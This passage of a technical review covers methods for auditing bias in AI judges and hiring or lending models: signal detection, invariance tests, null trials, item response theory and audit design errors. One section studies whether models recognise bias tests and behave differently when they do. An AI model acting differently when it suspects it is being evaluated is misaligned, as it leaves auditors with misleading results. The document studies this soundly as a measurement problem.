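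The best auditor also depended on the task. When the misleading cue was the user's opinion, Qwen's accuracy on the factual questions was 65.5% without an audit, 64% with GPT-4o as the auditor and 89% with GLM-5. For the same cue, GPT-4o was the best auditor when the task was to choose between two written answers, raising accuracy from 25.5% to 53%.

Wang and colleagues assume that the operator has to keep the first model, for example because of cost or a contract. An operator who is free to replace it could more simply use Kimi alone, which averaged 88.6% accuracy over the four cues. Qwen with an auditor specially chosen for each cue had about the same accuracy, although the two figures do not come from exactly the same questions.

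### Access, unfamiliar biases and decoys

These methods differ in what an operator needs to use them and in how thoroughly they were tested on biases they were not designed to reduce.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on other biases? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model's activations while it runs | Yes, but in one study random directions worked as well, and in the other a different bias's direction was much weaker |
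| Training on biased wrong answers | The model's weights and ranked pairs of answers | No, training and testing used the same types of bias |
| CaLLM | The judge's stated confidence, the texts and human labels | Yes, it reduced three biases without being told about them |
| Second model | Both models' outputs, including the first one's reasoning, and labelled questions for choosing the auditor | No, the choice of auditor used the same four cues |

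Steering and retraining are mostly limited to open models, while CaLLM and a second model can work with a judge available only through a company's online service. If the judge returns only a letter, the auditor has no reasoning to inspect.

None of these experiments tested a remedy on a true decoy. JudgeBiasBench and CaLLM compare two answers at a time, so they have no place for a third option. An auditor could read a longer list, but it would see the decoy too. Training could be adapted by showing the judge the same two candidates with and without a decoy. But the reward would have to change, because nurses A and B are equally good and neither choice is correct. Developers could reward the judge for keeping the odds of choosing A over B the same whether or not the decoy is present. They could also include cases in which a real difference should change the verdict, so that the judge does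 not learn to ignore real differences.

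## Measurement methods borrowed from psychology

A developer who trains a judge to resist decoys must check that it still notices real differences. Average accuracy is a poor test of this, because a judge can become more lenient or stop responding to small but important changes without its accuracy changing. Psychologists have long had similar problems with human observers, exam markers and test questions, and researchers have applied several of their methods to language models.

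### Signal detection

Signal detection theory treats a judge as an observer that gathers some amount of evidence against each item and flags the item when the evidence passes a threshold. The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad items that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of good items that it flags by mistake. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

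where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of item apart, and it is zero when the judge flags both at the same rate. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the judge demands before it flags something. A negative c means that it flags readily, and a positive c that it is reluctant.

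Suppose that a filter checks web pages for false health claims, first without a decoy and then with one beside each page.

| | Without a decoy | Beside a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| False pages flagged (H) | 90% | 80% |
| Sound pages flagged (FA) | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 85% | 85% |
| d' | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| c | −0.22 | +0.22 |

When a page appears beside a decoy, the filter still tells false pages from sound ones equally well, but it is more lenient and misses twice as many false pages. This change can be missed if only accuracy is measured, because the filter also wrongly flags fewer sound pages. If false pages are rare, accuracy can even rise. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pages are false, the filter without a decoy misses 10 false pages and wrongly flags 180 sound ones, so its accuracy is 81%. With a decoy, it misses 20 and wrongly flags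 90, and its accuracy rises to 89%.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models with similar accuracy but opposite behaviour. On a test of when an AI agent should call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

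Shifts in the criterion can also be very large. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review in the prompt always revealed the violation. Some prompts also included an account of the assistant's work, ranging from a four-step summary to a detailed report with the claim that everything had been verified.

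The judges rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations when given no account and 100% when given the most detailed one, so a confident account did not make them more gullible. However, the accounts led some judges to reject more good recommendations. In the most affected model, these false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. A test that used only bad recommendations would have missed this effect and made the judges look nearly perfect. Stating which restaurant each review described reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them in the affected models.

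Instructions often shift the criterion too. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average c was 0.30 for prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower for the refusing prompts in every model. Sensitivity changed less, with an average d' of 2.46 for prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 for prompts that stressed evidence. Likewise, with an instruction to watch for misinformation, the filter might catch more false pages only because it flags more pages of every kind.

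### What can go wrong with d' and c

A criterion measured on one set of items does not carry over to another. If the sound pages in a test are unusually suspicious, the false-alarm rate rises and the filter looks stricter than it would elsewhere. Dong and colleagues tried to solve this by computing the evidence in each question with a fixed rule. A question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is wise. If the room is v steps from normal and the tool changes it by m steps, the evidence for using the tool is

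E = |v| − |v + m|

For a room at −2, a humidifier that adds 2 gives E = 2 − 0 = 2, and a dehumidifier that removes 3 gives E = 2 − 5 = −3. The tool is worth using when E is above zero. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the point where the curve crosses 50%, measures the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so an operator has reason to measure again after an update. But these criteria did not consistently predict the models' criteria on other benchmarks, so although the common scale makes models comparable, it doesn't show how any of them will behave on an operator's own material.

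A model that prefers the word "no" can also appear to have a strict criterion. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether using the tool was a mistake. A preference of size b for "no" raises the crossing point to τ + b in the original wording and lowers it to τ − b in the reversed wording. For instance, crossing points of 3.5 and −2.5 give a true criterion (τ) of 0.5 and a word preference (b) of 3. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance came from a preference for "no".

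Changing the criterion can neither cause nor correct a negative d', so a negative value points to a different problem. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models and their assistant versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Classifiers based on word frequencies separated the human newspaper texts from the AI ones almost perfectly, but the assistant version of Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.30 on the same texts because it leaned more strongly toward "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones.

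Laubrock calculated d' from the log-odds of the two answers because the answers themselves often did not vary. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The order of the two options in the prompt also had a large effect. Before assistant training, OLMo 2 called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other.

The formulas for d' and c also assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the probability each model assigned to its own answers as the evidence. The variances were unequal in all 42 conditions. When variances are unequal, moving the threshold alone changes the calculated d'. Suppose the evidence against sound pages averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence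 against false pages averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 1 gives a d' of 1.67, and a threshold of 0 gives 1.33. An operator can avoid this problem by collecting graded ratings and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

Cacioli also found that changing the temperature, which controls randomness, shifted both sensitivity and the criterion, so an audit should hold it fixed. Prompting the models to be cautious barely moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity. This conflicts with Gupta and Tanwisuth's result, perhaps because Cacioli tested small models on trivia questions.

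Perfect scores cause another difficulty, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to the number flagged and one to the total. With this correction, a judge that makes no mistakes has a d' of about 3.7 if tested on 15 false and 15 sound pages, but about 6 if tested on 400 of each. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on no more than 30 requests, compared with 850 for the open models, so their figures for these two are much less precise.

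### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Many tests for bias change something irrelevant and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gives every page the same verdict passes all of them. In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore combined this kind of test with its opposite. They measured two quantities:

- Invariance, S, is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
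- Construct sensitivity, R, is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes. The construct is the property that the judge is supposed to measure.

A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes it after every edit, however trivial, has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, yet a simple average of S and R gives each a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of S and R is possible, because the two concern different edits. Work on making judges more consistent could therefore raise S to 1 and still leave R at 0.

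The experiment concerned whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some relevant edits widened the claim's scope, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins", and others strengthened it, for example from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The irrelevant edits changed formatting, tone or word order. Language models wrote and screened the edits, but three people decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more than the evidence supported.

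This human check kept 246 of the 288 relevant edits but only 96 of the 190 irrelevant ones. It removed every irrelevant edit designed to lengthen the text, partly because padding such as "as is well known" adds a claim of its own. An audit that relied on a model to write harmless edits could therefore penalise a judge for responding to a real change.

Reacting to smaller differences can also raise a judge's R but lower its S. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers collected graded verdicts and set a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above.

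| Judge | Invariance (S) | Construct sensitivity (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

The judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of the edits that should have changed them, compared with 5.5% of those that should not have. The two judges with the highest invariance had the lowest sensitivity, so a test of invariance alone would have ranked the least sensitive judges highest. The judges responded to 38% of edits that widened a claim's scope, 26% of those that strengthened its wording, and 21% of those that removed a hedge. The low rate for removed hedges is a concern for a filter of health pages, because changing "may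 help" to "helps" can make a sound page misleading.

The seven models did not include any of the most capable ones of late 2026, which may do better. R can also be low because the scale is too coarse to register a small change. But R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction, so a fair audit would also check the direction.

The same idea works when the text stays fixed and the rule changes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests whether a model changes its verdict on a post when two moderation rules call for different labels, and keeps the same verdict when they call for the same label. Models tended to overreact to rules about surface expression and often flagged mild, joking or quoted language as unsafe.

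### Test sets that surface features can solve

Researchers usually show that an AI judge works by measuring how often it agrees with the labels in a public test set. To find out how much of that agreement is possible without judging quality, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features of paired answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors matched 55–67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons.

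An attempt to remove a bias can also reverse it. RewardBench, another test set, limits the length of the better answers so that judges cannot succeed by favouring long ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer picks the better one 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance, at 54.7%, probably because it shows each pair of answers in three styles.

Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that high agreement is not evidence of a valid judge. A judge that agrees with 90% of MT-Bench's votes must be using something beyond surface features, at least in the form the predictors used them. The predictors also learned from the labels, which an ordinary judge does not. The result is better read as a baseline. Agreement of 67% on MT-Bench is almost no evidence that a judge is valid, and an operator should report how far a judge's agreement exceeds what surface features can achieve.

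### Null trials with identical texts

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge's preference between two identical texts "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces even in the dark. The correct verdict is a tie, so any preference must come from something other than the content, such as position.

The experiment used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, each with a better and a worse answer. Each judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of that answer and, separately, with a worse answer of similar length. Each judge used both a neutral prompt and a stricter one.

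| Judge and prompt | Preferences between copies | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

A judge that always declared a tie would pass every null trial without ever choosing an answer. To count as useful, a judge had to choose the better answer often enough that the lower end of its margin of error was at least 75%. Both Qwen models failed this requirement with the strict prompt, although they never preferred one copy to the other in null trials. The first chose the better answer in only 59% of cases, while the second missed the threshold by half a percentage point.

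Whether the strict prompt is worse depends on the cost of a tie. Over 204 comparisons with different answers, Qwen2.5 made 35 wrong choices and 1 tie with the neutral prompt. With the strict one it made 16 wrong choices and 67 ties, and gave one unusable answer. If a wrong choice and an unusable answer each cost 1 and a tie costs t, the total costs are equal when

35 + t = 17 + 67t, or t ≈ 0.27

The strict prompt is better if a tie does less than about a quarter as much harm as a mistake, for example because a person can easily settle the tie.

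Seeing no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 2.9% for 102 trials. An operator needs at least 59 error-free trials to put the bound below 5%. The two preferences of gpt-oss gave an upper bound of 6.0%, so it missed the 5% limit even though it chose the better answer more often than any other judge in the table.

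A judge that passes a test with identical texts may still show a position effect with different ones. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it chose by position in 58 of 60 pairs of different answers that met the same number of requirements. Identical texts may be too easy to recognise as copies or as a test.

The mix of test items also affects the overall result. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 trials in which both texts were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling these trials with those on ordinary texts gives an error rate of 67%, which describes neither group. In a larger test with 485 questions, another Qwen judge passed both parts overall with the strict prompt, but agreed with the labels in only 38% of comparisons about following precise instructions. The overall pass would have misled an operator whose filter mainly checks such instructions.

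### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. The quality of an answer takes the place of the pupil's ability, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of a test question. The probability that an answer of quality θ gets a score of at least k is

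P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α measures how sharply the score responds to quality. If θ is 1, α is 2 and β₄ is 0.5, the answer has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt raises β₄ to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the answer is the same. This drop can be attributed to the prompt because the model uses one estimate of each answer's quality for all prompt wordings.

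Choi and colleagues scored text and images with seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the original prompts and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They checked whether each score stood for a similarly narrow range of quality in every version, and allowed a variation of up to 10%. They also calculated marginal reliability,

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

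and required at least 0.7. No judge met both standards on every task. More detailed instructions generally made the scores less sensitive to wording, and moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability, while a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

The main weakness of the method is that it infers quality from the judge's own scores. If a judge always rewards long answers, its estimates of "quality" will be consistent but will measure length. In the image results, the judges were consistent, with marginal reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation between their scores and human ratings was close to zero. Choi and colleagues therefore treat comparison with people as a separate step.

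A related method, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates how strict each judge is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to people and language models that rate summaries. It models the log-odds of a score over the next lower one as

quality of the item − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for the higher score

If one judge is stricter than another by 0.5, its odds of giving the higher score are e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, times the other's. Estimating strictness this way allows a fair comparison even when one judge happened to get worse items, provided the judges' sets of items overlap enough. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the approach for hate speech and treats a poor fit as information about the judges, the items or the definition of hate speech, instead of adjusting the model until it fits. Poor fit can also help reveal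 context effects. A judge that becomes lenient only beside a decoy has no single level of strictness, so its scores should fit the model badly, but only if the data include the same items with and without decoys.

### Reliability and the sample of items

Classical reliability statistics are attractive because many of them need neither correct labels nor repeated runs. One of the best known, KR-20, measures whether yes-or-no checks on the same answers tend to agree. With K checks, it is

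KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²]

where p is the share of answers that pass a given check and s² is the variance of the total scores. Suppose that there are ten checks and half the answers pass each one, so that Σp(1 − p) is 2.5. If the totals have a variance of 5, KR-20 is 0.56. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 3, it is 0.19. A judge that never makes a mistake would get both results.

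Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the problem with constructed answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points and known correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned verdicts in a usable format for 180 answers, and 4.7% of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so anyone who read KR-20 as the judge's reliability would have rated even a perfect judge as poor.

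The close match was partly luck. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered within answers, which raised it back up. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.7%, Zhu changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. Two other statistics had similar problems. One, which a reader could mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, was between 0.54 and 0.68 when every verdict was correct.

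Claude was too lenient. It wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those it contained. These error rates were more informative than KR-20, which does not measure leniency. Zhu recommends that, where labels exist, researchers calculate any reliability figure for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, and report the two together.

Zhu makes a similar objection to Choi and colleagues, who take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Marginal reliability also depends on how much the items differ. On one task, judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53. If nearly all the replies were understandable, they varied little, and even a good judge would have scored badly.

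Generalizability theory divides measurement error among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, whereas classical theory has a single error term (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). It can estimate the error from a source only if that source varies in the data. Data from one judge with one prompt can't show how much scores differ between judges, and repeating the same prompt measures only random variation between runs. To measure how much the instruction's wording matters, an operator has to use several wordings on the same items.

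### The methods compared

| Method | Question answered | Data needed | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection | Does the judge tell good items from bad, and how readily does it flag them? | Correct labels for both kinds of item, and ideally graded verdicts | With unequal variances, a change of threshold alone can change d' |
| Invariance and construct sensitivity | Does the verdict hold after irrelevant edits and change after relevant ones? | Pairs of original and edited texts that people have checked | "Harmless" edits that change the meaning |
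| Surface-feature baseline | How much agreement with a test set is possible without judging quality? | The test set's texts and labels | Scoring items singly when the judge sees them in pairs |
| Null trials | Does the judge invent a preference between identical texts? | At least 59 error-free pairs to put the upper bound below 5%, plus pairs with a real difference | A judge that always declares a tie passes |
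| Item response theory | Do scores keep the same meaning when the prompt's wording changes? | Scores for many items under several wordings | A consistent bias looks like reliable measurement |
| Many-facet Rasch model | How strict is each judge, allowing for the items it rated? | Scores from several judges on overlapping items | One severity figure can hide a shift that depends on context |
| Classical reliability (KR-20) | Do the checks on a checklist rank the items consistently? | One set of verdicts | The result depends on how much the items differ |
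| Generalizability theory | How much error comes from wording, items or occasions? | Scores that vary each source of interest | A source held fixed cannot show up as error |

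## When the design of an audit produces its result

Two careful audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions. Research on hiring discrimination is the clearest example, because many teams have asked similar models similar questions. Most of the known design errors in tests for social bias can also occur in tests for cognitive bias.

### Applications that differ only in the name

In a correspondence audit, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ in only one feature, usually the applicant's name. If one kind of name gets more replies, the name must be the reason. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, in which names typical of White Americans got 50% more callbacks than names typical of Black Americans. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a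 2022 experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of résumés for real job postings, one résumé at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs in which the two résumés got different answers affect the gap. With GPT-3.5, the White name alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443, so the gap in favour of White names was

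(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias has reversed between generations. The evidence for the older generation is thin, however, because GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested, and another team found in 2023 that Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities.

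The average gap also doesn't show how often the two answers in a pair differed. With Llama 3.1 8B, they differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Given the 3.0-point gap, the model favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may come from the connotations of particular names, and others from run-to-run variation, which can occur even with randomness set to zero.

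### Why the results conflict

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found that models penalised them, and two had mixed results. Differences between models cannot explain all of this disagreement, because in one audit GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports mixed evidence from India too. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another detected no significant effect of changing the names in interview transcripts.

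Lukk suspected that the format of the question affected audit results and had 14 models assess 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests singly on a five-point scale, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants with the same request. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower. For Black applicants, the ratings showed an advantage of 0.09 points and the rankings showed no effect. These differences are small, but the direction of the measured bias for Asian applicants depended on the format.

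An audit's result also depends on how it signals a user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three kinds of advice, indicating the user's race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, one signal clearly pointed to a higher outcome for Black users and another to a lower one. An audit with a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, and changing the dialect also changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request.

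An audit can overstate bias if the versions it compares differ in more than the trait being tested. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. When the researchers used the same descriptions in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns still detectably raised the estimate in three of four models in one role, but in only one of four in the other. In those cases, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap. The models' lists of recommended jobs hardly differed by gender, so an audit of those lists alone would have found little difference.

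Simple test prompts can also miss a bias that appears in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when prompts contained only basic instructions and a résumé. When they added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female applicants.

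### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they paired each of 12 applications with 40 names, five for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups.

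The models judged the applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four applicants that allowed ties. In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality as well as in the applicant's race, so that no single list looked like a test of bias. Across all the lists, each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so the researchers could separate the effect of race from those of quality and position.

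The audit included 36 planned comparisons, with four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men) for each combination of three fields and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests of effects that do not exist would give 1.8 false alarms on average, so the analysis corrected for the number of tests. No difference was statistically significant after the correction. Black names got slightly higher ratings in hiring, by 0.047 points (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), and in lending, by 0.045. These could be real effects that are too small for the audit to confirm.

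Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions in the ranking (0.03 to 0.18). This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the difference is too uncertain to establish that position mattered more. If an audit always listed one group first, the position effect alone could look like discrimination.

### Planted effects and equivalence bounds

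Finding no significant difference is informative only if the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings and running their analysis on the altered data.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
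| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but only the two larger disparities are distinguishable from zero. The disputed ranking effect, 0.067 positions, is in the range where the audit is unreliable. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the statistical analysis. If a model infers little about race from a name, the audit can miss a bias that a stronger signal would reveal. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well the models infer race from the names.

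An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance and calculates a 90% confidence interval,

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, an effect as large as the margin is unlikely. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as margins. The table gives their hiring results for Black names compared with White names.

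| Outcome | Estimate | 90% interval | Margin | Effect of that size ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | +0.047 | +0.01 to +0.08 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, first sample (positions) | +0.03 | −0.12 to +0.17 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, enlarged sample (positions) | +0.008 | −0.04 to +0.05 | 0.067 | Yes |

The first sample of 150 lists was too small to settle the question about rankings, so the researchers added 600 more after seeing the result, which they disclose. The rankings in lending and triage were still too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.067. The ranking test also takes its margin from Lukk's result for Asian applicants, while its interval is for Black applicants, so it does not rule out the specific penalty that Lukk found.

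Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, which they describe as a departure from earlier side-by-side audits. Part of the published reversal may come from forcing models to rank equal applicants. When they ran Lukk's materials on their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

### A reversal caused by the schedule

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested two rewordings of the rating instruction. With both, Black applicants appeared to go from a slight advantage to a clear disadvantage.

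| Instruction | Average rating, Black names | Average rating, White names | Difference in quality of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names reassigned | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, names reassigned | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The reversal arose because the program that assigned names had put Black names on weaker applications in the reworded tests. Those applications had scored 0.43 or 0.44 points lower under the original instruction (last column). Suppose a program pairs 12 applications with 40 names by going through both lists in order, restarting each list when it reaches the end. Because 4 divides both numbers, application 1 only ever gets names 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 37. If those ten names come mostly from one group, any weakness in application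 1 looks like a penalty for that group. After the researchers gave every application the same mix of groups, the reversal disappeared.

### Whether models recognise the test

In Lukk's experiment, models also divided $10,000 among applicants. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias and behaved accordingly, or they may have split the money equally because that is the correct way to treat identical requests.

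Vohra and Ravikiran added two kinds of list to help separate these explanations. In one, the four applications were identical except for an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. In the other, a placebo, the applications differed in quality but all the names came from the same group. They then showed each model its own earlier request and asked it to say what the request was for, either in its own words or by choosing from a list of possible purposes.

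| What differed between the four applicants | Lists with all four tied | Called a fairness or bias test, own words | Called a fairness test, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality only (placebo) | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models ranked otherwise identical applications as ties whether they differed in race or in a hobby, so the ties are not specific to race. They described both kinds of list as fairness tests equally often. Recognizing a test and seeing near-identical applications always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show that recognition caused the ties. The instruction also allowed equal ranks, which makes a tie the obvious answer for four applications that differ in only one such detail.

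The last column also shows that the question used to measure recognition can itself lead models to report it. The placebo lists contained no racial contrast, yet the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of them when that option was available. Anyone who relied on the multiple-choice question would have concluded that the disguise had failed.

A more direct method is to tell the model it is being tested and leave the task unchanged. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values influence their answers, reports that adding such a note greatly reduced bias. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The findings are compatible because an explicit note, unlike a model's own passing remark, may work as an instruction to be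 careful.

Models can also react to the style of a test without identifying it as a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to complete sentences about people with traits such as long hair. Mentioning gender in the prompt or phrasing it as a task made the models use "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned from their training data what answers to bias tests usually look like.

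### Bias produced by typing errors

Many audits use clean, edited text, but filters often process posts full of typing errors. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four judges read 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two employees lacked stamina, and decided whether each answer pointed to the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues then introduced typing errors into about 30% of the words and repeated the test.

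| Judge | "Neither" became a named person | A named person became "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

With Llama, the errors turned about 11% of the "neither" verdicts into a named person, but only 0.1% of the verdicts that named a person into "neither". About 10% of those that named a person switched to the other person. Random guessing would also move verdicts away from "neither" more often than toward it, but only about twice as often, because two of the three possible answers name a person. The more robust judges changed few verdicts, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant imbalance.

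Ryu and colleagues call this fabricated bias, though they did not check whether the person named was the one the stereotype suggests. Still, the result creates a problem for comparisons, because a fragile judge may report more bias on a website whose posts contain more typing errors, even when the content is as neutral as another website's.

### Rewording the instruction or replacing the judge

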